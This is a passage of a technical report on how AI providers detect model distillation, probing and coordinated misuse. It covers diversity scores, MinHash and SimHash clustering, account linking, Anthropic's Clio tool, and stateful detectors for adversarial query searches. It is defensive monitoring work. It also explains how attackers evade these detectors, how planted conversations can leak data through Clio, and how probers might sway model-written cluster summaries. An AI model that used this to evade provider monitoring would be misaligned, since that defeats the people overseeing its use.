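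The mean also changes little when only a small group of outputs is similar. Suppose an account has 1,000 completely unrelated outputs, and 50 of them are replaced with copies of one text. The mean rises from 0 to 0.002, the Vendi score falls from 1,000 to 822, and the share of outputs with a near-identical neighbour rises from 0 to 5%. Ordinary outputs are never completely unrelated, so the fall in the Vendi score would be harder to notice in practice, but the share with a near-identical neighbour would still be easy to read.

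*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes versions of the Vendi score that give more weight to large groups or to rare outputs, depending on a setting called the order. The ordinary score has order 1. At order 2, the score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues, the same formula as the effective number of clusters but with eigenvalues in place of cluster shares. At infinite order, it is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. For the notices and recipes, the score falls from 2.87 at order 0.5 to 2.19 at order 2 and 1.90 at infinite order. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplication, so infinite order would suit a provider looking for one dominant group.

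### What distorts the scores

Most of these measures change with the number of outputs, even when the customer's behaviour doesn't. Each additional output is another possible near-copy of the others, so nearest-neighbour similarity and the share of duplicates tend to rise. If an application can return 10,000 different replies, all equally likely, about 0.5% of the outputs will be duplicates after 100 requests and about 37% after 10,000. The exception is mean pairwise similarity, which doesn't tend to rise or fall with sample size, though it is noisier in small samples.

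The Vendi score can't exceed the number of outputs, so it usually grows as a window fills. Ospanov and Farnia (2024) studied how long this growth lasts for images in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*. With cosine similarity and embeddings of 768 numbers, the score had almost stopped growing at 5,000 images. With a Gaussian kernel, which turns distances into similarities, it was still rising at 20,000. The order-2 score had nearly settled before 10,000 in both cases. A window of 1,500 outputs may therefore be too small for a stable Vendi score.

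Fixed-size subsamples correct for most of this. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) compares sets of different sizes by drawing 100 random subsets of equal size from each and averaging their self-BLEU. A provider could do the same with any of these measures, for example by drawing 100 subsets of 200 outputs from both the window and baseline traffic. But subsampling usually separates rare duplicates. Two matching outputs in a window of 1,500 will both land in any given subset of 200 less than 2% of the time, so the provider should search the whole window for duplicates and use subsamples only to compare scores.

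Text length has a similar effect, most clearly on distinct-n. Imagine a program that picks words at random from a vocabulary of 10,000. Its first 1,000 words will include about 952 different ones, for a distinct-1 of 0.95. After 100,000 words it will have used practically the whole vocabulary, and distinct-1 will be 0.10. The usual correction divides the number of different words N by the number expected from random picks, where V is the size of the vocabulary and C is the number of words in the text:

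$$\text{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

*Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found that the original score fell almost linearly as dialogue samples grew longer, while the corrected score held steady. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the corrected score independent of length. That is probably too strong, because the formula assumes that every word is equally likely, and in real language some words, such as "the", are far more common than others.

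Compression ratios also rise with length. Shaib and colleagues measured a ratio of 2.62 for news articles averaging 452 words, and 2.37 for the first three sentences of the same articles. When they cut all the texts for each article to the same length, both ratios were 2.27, so the apparent difference in repetition had come from length alone.

Cutting texts also has drawbacks. *SPA* (2026), a study of training data, drops texts shorter than 100 words and cuts the rest to 100. A provider that did this would lose short outputs such as "No defects found" unless it counted them first. Cutting also keeps the opening of each output, which is often the most formulaic part. This may be why the ratio for summaries by the Llama-2 model rose from 2.54 to 2.96 after cutting in one of Shaib and colleagues' two news collections.

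The word-based measures also depend on the language of the text. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so a program has to segment the text before it can count words. Turkish and Finnish add many endings to a word, which lowers the overlap between sentences that say the same thing. A Cyrillic letter takes twice the space of an unaccented Latin one in a typical file, and a compressor can remove much of the extra space, so a Russian text would tend to have a higher compression ratio than its English translation. The main comparisons of these measures used English text, so their figures may not carry over to other languages.

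An embedding measure also depends on what its encoder represents. In *emb-diversity*, Su and colleagues compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same topics. An encoder trained to represent meaning gave the two groups nearly the same mean similarity, 0.175 for people and 0.176 for models. An encoder trained to represent style gave 0.652 for people and 0.911 for models. A style encoder would therefore make the outputs sent to a provider's ordinary customers look alike, because the same model wrote them all. Scores from different encoders aren't comparable, so a provider that changes its encoder has to recalculate its baseline.

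### What comparisons of the measures found

Shaib and colleagues tested word-based measures on summaries of news articles by six language models. The compression ratio correlated strongly with most of the others, including measures like distinct-n, so it can replace them and takes much less time to compute. For a collection of about 50,000 texts, they estimated that self-BLEU and similar pairwise scores would take between 48 and 800 hours. They still recommend self-BLEU for smaller sets because it correlates only weakly with the compression ratio. But its values for the models' summaries ranged only from 0 to 0.047, which would make it hard for a provider to set a threshold.

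Their comparison of five collections of training instructions is closer to the distillation case. Language models wrote most of the text in two of them, Unnatural Instructions and Alpaca, which had the highest compression ratios with length controlled (6.04 and 3.30). The other three ranged from 2.37 to 2.83. Text that people collect from a model in bulk may well be unusually repetitive, but five collections built for different purposes are weak evidence of this.

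Zhang and colleagues compared twelve measures on sets of four sentences, using as the standard GPT-4o's ratings, which agreed with human judgements 80.6% of the time. Embedding-based measures matched these ratings more reliably than word-based ones, which gave high diversity scores even to sentences with randomly shuffled words. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found that a measure based on grouping outputs by meaning did not correlate consistently with measures of wording. A provider therefore can't assume that one kind of measure will substitute for the other.

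Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of embedding measures in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. They then scored 21 measures on how correctly each ranked the sets, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking. Graph entropy averaged 0.88, nearest-neighbour distance 0.82 and the Vendi score 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did so much worse that they advise against using it at all, although its performance varied considerably with the encoder.

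A provider shouldn't adopt that ranking unchanged, because every set in the test covered at least ten topics. The test left out accounts whose outputs are all about one thing, which is the case that suits the mean best. Graph entropy, which ranked first, is unsuited to that case because it measures how evenly each output's distances to the others are spread, regardless of how large they are. Four refund notices with pairwise similarities of 0.9 therefore get the same score, 4.39, as four outputs on different subjects with pairwise similarities of 0.2. The set of notices and recipes gets 3.45.

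Graph entropy also varies very little. When *emb-diversity* mixed text from four sources, the score stayed between 6,897 and 6,903, against a maximum of about 6,907 for 1,000 texts. Su, Wegmann and colleagues tested only whether the measures ranked sets correctly, but a provider also has to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm.

The table pairs measures with the patterns a provider might look for. It omits distinct-n because the compression ratio gives similar information without requiring a choice of sequence length, and it omits self-BLEU because it is too slow for large volumes. The pairings are based on the measures' formulas and on tests with other kinds of text, so a provider would need to check them on its own traffic.

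| Pattern in the outputs | Measure to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identical labels, refusals or short replies | Share of exact duplicates | One changed word is enough to avoid it |
| The same text with small edits | Jaccard overlap of three-word sequences | Misses paraphrases and depends on length |
| A repeated form with changing subjects | Compression ratio of the parts of speech | The model's own style raises it for every customer |
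| The same content in different words | Share of outputs with a nearest neighbour above a set similarity | Rises with the number of outputs and doesn't show how large the groups are |
| A whole window on one narrow subject | Mean pairwise cosine similarity | Hides separate groups |
| Several dense groups | Vendi score together with nearest-neighbour similarity | Depends on sample size and encoder |
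| One group that dominates the window | Vendi score of infinite order | Ignores everything except the largest direction |
| Unusually wide variety | Vendi score of order 0.5, compared with baseline windows of equal size | Pooled traffic from many customers is also varied |
| Heavy repetition across millions of outputs | Compression ratio | Rises with text length and misses paraphrases |

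## Finding clusters across many outputs and accounts

The measures in the previous section describe a window as a whole. To find a campaign that runs across many accounts, a provider also has to know which outputs resemble each other, and that takes far more computation. *Finding Similar Items*, a chapter of a data-mining textbook, estimates that a laptop making one comparison per microsecond would need almost six days to compare every pair in a set of a million documents. Ten million outputs make about 5 × 10¹³ pairs, which would take more than a year and a half at that rate.

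Comparing every pair of outputs would spend most of the time on pairs with nothing in common. A provider can skip most of these pairs by first sorting the outputs into buckets where similar texts are likely to land together, then comparing only the texts that share a bucket. The same methods work on prompts. Most of the published experience with these methods comes from cleaning up document collections, not from API traffic.

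### Near-duplicates in wording

MinHash estimates the Jaccard overlap of two texts by comparing their signatures, which are short lists of numbers. A program builds each signature in three steps.

1. It normalises the text, as in the count of exact duplicates, and lists its shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words or characters. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) removes accents as well.
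2. It applies a hash function, which turns each shingle into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same shingle. It keeps only the smallest number.
3. It repeats the second step with, say, 100 different hash functions. The 100 smallest numbers are the signature.

This works because each shingle that occurs in either of two texts is equally likely to have the smallest hash number. If the shingle with the smallest number occurs in both texts, both have the same smallest number, and otherwise they don't. The chance of a match is therefore the number of shared shingles divided by the number that occur in either text, which is the Jaccard overlap. The two refund notices in the previous section shared five of nine three-word runs, so about 56 of their 100 signature numbers should match.

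Signatures make each comparison cheap but don't reduce the number of comparisons. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) does that. The program cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and puts two outputs in the same bucket if they agree on every number in a band. A pair that shares a bucket in at least one band becomes a candidate for closer comparison. If the pair's overlap is s, all r numbers in a given band agree with probability sʳ. The band fails to match with probability 1 − sʳ, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance that the pair becomes a candidate is

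$$P = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

The table gives this probability for two settings. The first is the example in *Finding Similar Items*, and the second is used in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a study of multilingual training data.

| Overlap s | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.053 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.92 |
| 0.9 | above 0.9999 | 0.9996 |

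With 20 bands of 5, a pair with an overlap of 0.8 almost always becomes a candidate, while a pair with an overlap of 0.3 does so about one time in twenty. Unrelated texts overlap much less than that. If a typical pair had an overlap of 0.05, about 300 million of the 5 × 10¹³ pairs would become candidates, and the laptop could check them in roughly five minutes.

The stricter setting produces fewer false candidates but misses 8% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. In lecture slides for a Stanford course, Leskovec (2024) calls such misses the method's drawback. They matter less to a provider looking for large clusters than to someone looking for a single copied document, because an output in a cluster of 600 could match any of the other 599.

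Candidate matches still need checking. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) counts a MinHash match as a duplicate only if the edit similarity is above 0.8, meaning that the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other is less than a fifth of the longer text's length. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* skips an additional check in order to remove as many duplicates as possible. Deleting a web page by mistake does little harm, but a provider that may suspend a customer over a match has good reason to check it.

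It also helps to first collapse exact duplicates into one copy with a count. Otherwise, 100,000 copies of a stock refusal would share every bucket and create five billion candidate pairs.

Near-duplicates are also common in ordinary document collections. Shenoy, Kuo and colleagues (2017), in *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset*, applied MinHash and LSH to more than ten million medical notes. They attribute the duplication in such notes to templates, copying and pasting, and automated procedures. *LSHBloom* (2024) cites estimates that between 14% and 52% of the records in large web collections are near-duplicates. Its method saves memory by replacing the usual index with Bloom filters, compact tables that record whether a band has probably occurred before. A Bloom filter doesn't record which earlier text the band came from, so a provider could use one to count repeats but would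 need a fuller index to trace them to accounts.

### Similar meaning in different words

MinHash misses paraphrases because they share few shingles. A provider can instead compare embeddings using SimHash, which reduces each one to a short string of bits. The program picks, say, 64 random directions, and for each direction it records a 1 if the embedding points towards it and a 0 if the embedding points away. Two embeddings separated by an angle θ differ on any given bit with probability θ/180°.

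The two delivery notices from the first section have a cosine similarity of 0.96, or an angle of about 16°, so they should differ on about 6 of the 64 bits. The vectors for the first notice and the egg instruction are at right angles, so they should differ on about 32. Counting differing bits is much faster than multiplying hundreds of numbers, and the program can skip most comparisons by splitting the bits into bands, as with MinHash. SimHash also works directly on words, and *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) lists that version among the standard ways to remove duplicate text.

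Approximate nearest-neighbour search is the usual alternative for embeddings. Some indexes divide the embeddings into regions and search only the regions closest to the new output. Others link each embedding to several of its neighbours, and the search follows these links to embeddings closer and closer to the new output. Both can miss a true neighbour, and a provider can measure how often by also running an exact search on a few thousand outputs and comparing the results.

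### From similar pairs to clusters

Once a provider knows which pairs are similar, the simplest way to form clusters is to link every matching pair and treat each connected group as one cluster. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* does this with pairs whose estimated overlap is at least 0.8. The method works well for near-copies but is prone to chaining, where A and C end up in the same cluster because both match B, even if they have little in common with each other.

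Suppose a provider links outputs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and six outputs lie in a row with 20° between neighbours. Each neighbouring pair has a similarity of 0.94, so all six form one cluster, even though the first and last are 100° apart and have a similarity of −0.17. In real traffic, a refund notice might match a notice about a late parcel, which matches a note on grocery deliveries, and further links like these could put refund notices and soup recipes in the same cluster.

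DBSCAN, a clustering method from 1996, limits chaining by requiring enough nearby outputs at each step. Its two settings are a distance ε and a minimum number of points, MinPts. An output is a core point if at least MinPts outputs, counting itself, lie within ε of it. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster, together with any other outputs within ε of one of them. DBSCAN labels everything else an outlier. Setting MinPts to 2 is the same as joining every pair of outputs within ε of each other. At 10, a single row of outputs no longer links two groups, because each step needs ten outputs nearby. But a busy service may have that many outputs on every intermediate subject, so outputs pooled across accounts can still chain.

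The provider can easily recognise chained clusters afterwards by their low mean pairwise similarity, which it can calculate from the sum of each cluster's embeddings, as the previous section described. A cluster of reworded copies might have a mean of 0.85, whereas a chain of different subjects will have a much lower one. The provider can then split the chain by using a smaller ε.

One value of ε may not suit all traffic. For example, 200 answers produced from one template, with similarities around 0.95, might sit among 5,000 ordinary medical answers with similarities around 0.6. An ε wide enough to group the medical answers also puts the template answers in that cluster, and narrowing it enough to isolate the template answers turns most of the medical answers into outliers.

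HDBSCAN deals with this by trying all distances. It starts with a distance wide enough to connect everything, then shrinks it and records how the clusters split. When a piece with fewer members than a chosen minimum breaks off, HDBSCAN treats those members as outliers. It keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities. The medical answers and the template would appear as a cluster within a cluster, and HDBSCAN would keep whichever level is more stable. The main setting is the minimum cluster size, which is easier for a provider to choose than a distance because it only has to decide how small a group is worth investigating.

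Both methods work on a fixed set of outputs, but API traffic keeps arriving. A provider can instead compare each new output with the centres of the existing clusters. If the nearest centre is similar enough, the output joins that cluster and the centre moves slightly. Otherwise, the output starts a new cluster. The provider only has to store each cluster's centre, size, accounts and the date of its latest output.

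The clusters depend on the order in which outputs arrive. For example, three outputs might lie at angles of 0°, 20° and 40°, with an output joining a cluster only if it is within 21° of the centre. If the 20° output arrives first and the 0° output second, the centre moves to 10°, and the 40° output starts its own cluster. With a fixed centre, both would have joined the 20° output. A moving centre can also drift as a popular subject changes during the week. A provider can therefore cluster the stream for quick alerts and rerun HDBSCAN on stored outputs overnight.

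### Turning clusters into numbers

Several numbers summarise the clusters in a window. The largest share is the fraction of outputs in the biggest cluster, and the outlier share is the fraction in no cluster. The effective number of clusters combines all the cluster shares pₖ:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

The effective number of clusters is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each cluster's share of the outputs. That sum is the probability that two outputs drawn at random with replacement come from the same cluster. If a window of 1,000 outputs has one cluster of 600, four clusters of 50 and 200 single outputs that each count as a cluster, the sum is 0.6² + 4 × 0.05² + 200 × 0.001² = 0.3702, so the effective number is 2.7. If the window instead has a hundred clusters of 10, the sum is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so the effective number is 100.

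| Measure | One cluster of 600, four of 50, 200 single outputs | A hundred clusters of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clusters, counting single outputs | 205 | 100 |
| Largest share | 60% | 1% |
| Outlier share | 20% | 0% |
| Effective number of clusters | 2.7 | 100 |

Counting every cluster ranks the two windows in the wrong order, because 200 of the 205 clusters in the first window contain only one output each.

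Clustering software usually gives all outliers the same label, and a program that treats this label as one big cluster can get the effective number badly wrong. In the first window the error is small, 2.4 instead of 2.7. But for a window of 1,000 unrelated outputs, the program returns 1 instead of 1,000, the same result as for a window of identical outputs.

The effective number also depends on the clustering settings. If a stricter distance splits the cluster of 600 into six clusters of 100, the effective number rises from 2.7 to 14 although the outputs are the same. A provider must therefore use the same settings and the same window size for baseline traffic as for the window it is checking.

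A high share of outliers can also be a sign of automated probing, because a program that collects one answer per topic, like the one in the first section, would produce almost only outliers.

### One account or three hundred

These numbers don't show which accounts received the outputs. If all 600 outputs in the large cluster went to one account, the customer is probably running a program, which might be a factory's defect checker or a prober's template. The provider can look at the account's other traffic and ask the customer about it.

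If a cluster of 600 similar outputs is spread across 300 accounts, with two outputs each, no single account's window will look unusual. The cluster might have formed because a government announced a new tax credit that morning and 300 people asked how to claim it, or because one operator divided the work among 300 accounts to keep each account's activity low. The text of the outputs may be the same in both cases, so the provider needs to know whether the accounts have anything else in common.

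Reports should therefore give the number of accounts in a cluster along with its size. A simple count of accounts can mislead when one account received most of the outputs. If one account received 580 of the 600 outputs and 20 others received one each, the count is 21, but the formula for the effective number, applied to the accounts' shares, gives 1.07. It gives 1 for the single account and 300 for the evenly divided cluster.

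### Linking accounts through rare clusters

A provider can compare accounts by the clusters their outputs fall into, which can link accounts that never received the same text. *Finding Similar Items* suggests a similar method for online shops that want to find customers with similar tastes. Two science-fiction readers may own few of the same books, so the shop can group the books first and then compare customers by the groups they buy from. It also notes that having even 20% of their purchases in common may be unusual enough for two customers to count as similar. Two accounts that share one cluster may belong to strangers with the same question, but sharing several unusual clusters is harder to explain by chance.

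Shared clusters should count for more when they are rare. *Datasets for Large Language Models* describes a similar rule for words, TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one text but uncommon in the whole collection. For accounts, if N is the total number of accounts and n꜀ the number with outputs in cluster c, a provider could score the link between accounts a and b as

$$L(a,b) = \sum_{c \,\in\, \text{shared}} \ln \frac{N}{n_c}$$

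With a million accounts, a cluster of phone case slogans that 50,000 of them share adds ln(20) = 3.0 to the score. A cluster that only 40 accounts share adds ln(25,000) = 10.1. Two accounts that share one rare cluster therefore score higher than two that share three popular ones.

Even sharing a rare cluster proves little by itself. Suppose there are 10,000 rare clusters, each containing 40 accounts drawn at random from the million. Each cluster contains 780 pairs of accounts, so about 7.8 million pairs would share a rare cluster by chance. Only about 60 pairs would share two, and the chance that even one pair would share three is about one in 3,000.

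Real customers don't choose their subjects at random, so coincidences are more common than this. Two dentists may share a dozen dental clusters, and thirty students with the same assignment will share one for every question. A provider can estimate how common such coincidences are by counting the rare clusters shared among customers it has good reason to believe are unconnected.

Ignoring popular clusters also saves work. The 10,000 rare clusters produce 7.8 million pairs to score, but a single cluster with 50,000 accounts produces 1.25 billion. But chaining can return at this stage. If the provider treats every linked pair as part of one network, a customer who is both a dentist and a chess player may connect all the dentists to all the chess players. It is safer to require at least two or three shared rare clusters for each link.

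The method works only on accounts with enough outputs to share several clusters. The reasoning-extraction campaign against OpenAI made about four requests per user, so few pairs of accounts could have had three clusters in common. A provider would have to link such accounts mainly through payment, network and timing records.

### Anthropic's Clio system

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public account of a provider clustering its own traffic. It describes Anthropic's tool of the same name for studying how people use Claude. The tool clusters summaries of whole conversations, including both prompts and outputs. The summaries mostly describe what the user asked for, so the clusters reflect prompts more than outputs.

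For each conversation, a small model writes a short answer to a fixed question, such as what task the user wants done. An encoder turns the answers into embeddings, and k-means groups them. K-means starts with k centres, then repeatedly assigns each embedding to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it. A larger model then reads a sample from each cluster, gives it a title and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy from broad subjects to narrow ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at $48.81 for 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, of which $45 went on the small model's answers.

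K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, even outliers. Tamkin and colleagues tried other methods but found that k-means worked surprisingly well, because types of conversation blend into one another instead of forming distinct groups. K-means is suitable for mapping general usage, but less so for finding a small, dense group within a popular subject, which a density-based method could separate from the conversations around it.

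The clusters also depend on the choice of question. If the question is about the topic, uses of one template on rainfall, rents and football will fall into different clusters. Tamkin and colleagues mention the user's prompting style as another possible question, which might group those uses together. Summaries also discard the exact wording, so a thousand copies of one answer look much like a thousand separate answers on the same subject. A provider would still need MinHash to tell them apart.

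Anthropic used Clio to find coordinated abuse, though most of it wasn't probing. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and staff identified the network only by investigating the accounts behind a large cluster. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexual role-play. A third investigation led to accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases. Tamkin and colleagues add that simple string matching would have missed several of these attempts. They describe the cases only in outline and give no detection or false-positive rates, so the examples show that clustering can expose a network of accounts but not how reliably.

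To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude generate 19,476 conversations on 20 known subjects in 15 languages. Clio grouped them into small clusters on its own, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 subjects. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for guessing, and stayed above 92% in every language. On a second set about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%. In a separate manual review of real clusters, about 3% of the conversations clearly or possibly didn't belong in their cluster.

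These figures measure how well requests are grouped by subject, not by who sent them. If a distiller's 10,000 requests for data analysis were put in the same cluster as an ordinary analyst's requests, that would count as a success. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio isn't useful for finding rare behaviour, and say that Anthropic doesn't act against accounts automatically on the basis of clusters alone.

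Clio's privacy steps conflict directly with the search for probing. In ordinary use, the models that summarise conversations and title clusters leave out private information, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the raw text and 1.5% of the summaries, and an automated check found none in the final descriptions.

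Requiring a minimum number of accounts per cluster would delete the cluster of 600 outputs from one account, however suspicious it was. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum sizes and the final removal step, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts. These investigations include some API traffic, but the published results come only from free and Pro use of the Claude.ai website. The analysis excludes customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data.

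Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and, in spring 2026, let three outside research institutions run their own studies with it. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR, which evaluates AI models, received results from about as many coding sessions. According to Anthropic's account of the pilot, staff reviewed every cluster description by hand before sharing it. The pilot included no API customers.

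*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) challenged Clio's privacy claims. Using a local copy of Clio and invented medical conversations, the researchers showed that planting conversations in the data can make a cluster description reveal another user's medical history. The attack worked in up to 65% of cases, and the automated privacy check did not reliably catch it. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described fixes it was exploring. An outside audit for the 2026 pilot found no way to identify users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that it didn't consider researchers or their acquaintances planting conversations. They doubt that any combination of informal safeguards will be enough, and contrast Clio with URANIA, which has mathematical privacy guarantees.

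A prober writes part of the text that the summarising model reads, and so might be able to influence a cluster's description and make a campaign look harmless, although Annamalai and colleagues tested only the theft of private information. A provider can check a cluster without relying on a model's summary by using MinHash, SimHash or embeddings of the original text, because these methods don't follow instructions contained in the text.

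## Reading the sequence: searches that proceed by small steps

Clustering ignores order, so HDBSCAN returns the same groups if a provider shuffles the requests in a window. But order is informative when someone is searching for an input that fools a classifier, because each request depends on earlier answers. Since 2019, researchers have built detectors for such searches, mostly for image classifiers and mostly using only the inputs. One detector from 2026 also uses the model's output scores, and provides the most direct evidence so far that outputs can help.

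### Why the queries are nearly equal

Chen and colleagues tested several searches, and one of them, the label-only version of an attack called NES, shows where the repetition comes from. To decide which way to move an image, the attacker picks four images very close to it and sends 50 slightly different copies of each. He estimates the model's confidence at each of the four from the share of its copies that get the label he wants. Each small step takes 200 queries, and under the default settings no pixel in a set of 50 copies moves by more than a thousandth of its range. The searches averaged 325,200 queries, or about 1,600 steps.

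Other methods need far fewer queries but use them in much the same way. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) report in *Mind the Gap* that one of them, HSJA, uses 96% of its queries to work out a direction. In *Blacklight* (2022), Li, Shan and colleagues measured eight search methods and found that consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of ordinary images.

### The early detectors

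Stateful Detection, the 2019 system by Chen and colleagues, keeps each account's recent images in a buffer. For every new image x, it finds the k closest images in the buffer and raises an alarm if their average distance is below a threshold τ:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|E(x)-E(x_j)\| < \tau$$

E is an encoder trained to place an image close to its own rotated, shifted or brightened copies. Chen and colleagues set k to 50 and used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. They chose τ so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone sent them in random order. After an alarm, the provider can empty the buffer and ban the account.

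The NES searches triggered 6,377 alarms on average. Searches with the Boundary Attack, which follows the border between two labels, took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that this design can raise at most one alarm per k + 1 queries, which is 51 here. Dividing both query counts by 51 gives about 6,376 and 289, so the detector raised practically every alarm it could. The false-positive rate is less reassuring. Chen and colleagues set it using unrelated pictures, so an estate agent who uploads eighty views of one kitchen might well trigger an alarm.

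Li and colleagues objected that a buffer for each account does little against someone with many accounts. In their example, Stateful Detection blocked 6 of an attack's 328 queries and the model answered the rest. They saw the same weakness in PRADA, which checks whether the distances between an account's queries have a normal distribution. Their own system, Blacklight, compares each image with those from every account:

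1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in a line and hashes every run of 20 (50 for large images). A CIFAR-10 picture produces 3,053 hashes.
3. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint, much as MinHash keeps the lowest.
4. It flags the picture if more than 25 of these hashes match the fingerprint of an earlier one.

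Li and colleagues ran the eight search methods on four image collections, with 500 or 1,000 attacks for each combination. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within eight queries, although the Boundary Attack took between 18 and 42. Blacklight flagged between 64% and 95% of the Boundary Attack's queries and at least 96% of the queries from every other method. The false-positive rate was below 0.1% on ordinary test pictures, 0.37% on a million photographs from ImageNet, and 1.74% on frames from videos of faces.

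These results are now mainly of historical interest. Attackers who adapt to the detector have since defeated Stateful Detection, Blacklight and similar systems, as Park and colleagues report.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

A detector that compares queries can catch more attacks by accepting looser matches, but looser matches also include more ordinary queries. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, turned this into a theorem. Let δ be the random step between an attacker's query and an earlier one, and M the average distance between two ordinary queries. The detector converts queries into features, stretching the distance between them by a factor of at least K_L and at most K_U. If α_fp is the chance that it matches two ordinary queries, the chance α_det that it catches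 the attacker's query has the limit

$$\alpha_{\text{det}} \le P\left(\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right)$$

A detector that matches queries whose features lie within τ of each other can only catch steps no longer than τ/K_L. The threshold τ can't exceed K_U M/(1 − α_fp), because a larger one would match too many ordinary pairs. Substituting this maximum into τ/K_L gives the formula.

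The more alike ordinary queries are, the smaller M is and the lower the limit on detection. In practice, the limit is loose. Reducing α_fp from 1% to 0.1% shortens the distance on the right by less than 1%, and a typical search step is so much smaller than M that the limit stays close to 100%. The theorem therefore shows only the direction of the trade-off.

Hooda and colleagues also measured the trade-off for Blacklight and for PIHA, a detector that uses a different kind of image hash. They sampled a million pictures from each of two collections. In every setting, a higher detection rate came with more false alarms, and the trade-off was worse when the attacker's queries were further apart. But spacing queries out gives the attacker a poorer estimate of the direction to move in.

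The false-alarm rate in the theorem applies to a single pair of queries, but a provider that pools queries from all its accounts compares each new query with many stored ones. If one ordinary pair in a million matched, and matches were independent, a new query would have a 63% chance of matching at least one of a million stored queries. Pooling therefore requires a much stricter matching rule than checking one account's short buffer.

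### Comparing the changes between queries

Park and colleagues try to improve on this trade-off by comparing the changes between queries instead of the queries themselves. For three consecutive queries, their measure, Delta Similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

$$\delta_i = x_i - x_{i-1}, \qquad DS_i = \cos(\delta_{i-1}, \delta_i)$$

Suppose an attacker tries the random steps u₁, u₂ and u₃ from the same image. The changes between his queries are u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. In an image with thousands of pixel values, random steps are almost exactly perpendicular and equal in length. The two changes therefore have a dot product of about −‖u‖² and a length of about √2‖u‖ each, so the cosine of the angle between them is about −0.5. If he tries each step forwards and then backwards, the same calculation gives about −0.71. Park and colleagues found peaks at −0.5 for HSJA and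 −0.71 for NES, and widely scattered values for ordinary images.

Their detector collects the last 256 values in a histogram and passes it to a small neural network trained on six search methods. The network recognised attacks by these methods at least 99.4% of the time, and attacks by two methods it had not been trained on 100% of the time. In the same experiment, Blacklight flagged 24% of the Boundary Attack's queries, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 64% for the same image collection. These rates evidently depend heavily on the target model and the attack's settings.

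The new detector's false-positive rate was 0% on street scenes filmed from a car, compared with 2.17% for Blacklight, and 1.29% on aerial infrared pictures, compared with 16.92%. But it still flagged 17.99% of nearly identical film frames, not far below Blacklight's 25.47%. Such frames also form a series of small, related changes, as when an actor slowly turns his head.

Delta Similarity is meaningful only if the three queries come from the same sequence, and pooled traffic mixes images from many customers. Park and colleagues therefore added a first stage that discards any image unlike the recent ones. With this stage, the detector caught more than 99% of the attack queries in mixed traffic.

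### Using the order of the output scores

As argued in the first section, the outputs of a search reveal little when they are only labels. But a classifier usually calculates a score for every possible label, and the provider has these scores even if the customer sees only the highest-scoring label. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) uses these scores, called soft labels, to separate searches from harmless runs of similar images.

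Lee and colleagues' detector first groups similar images by a randomised fingerprint. The matching is deliberately loose, so it misses few attacks but also passes many harmless groups to the next step. Once a group contains 15 images, the detector lists the model's score on each image, in order of arrival, for the label the model gave the first one. In a search, each query builds on earlier results, so the scores should drift. Lee and colleagues expect the scores for stills from a security camera, which are similar but harmless, to vary without a pattern.

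The Ljung–Box test measures whether scores depend on those before them. For n scores, with rₖ the correlation between scores that are k places apart, it calculates

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

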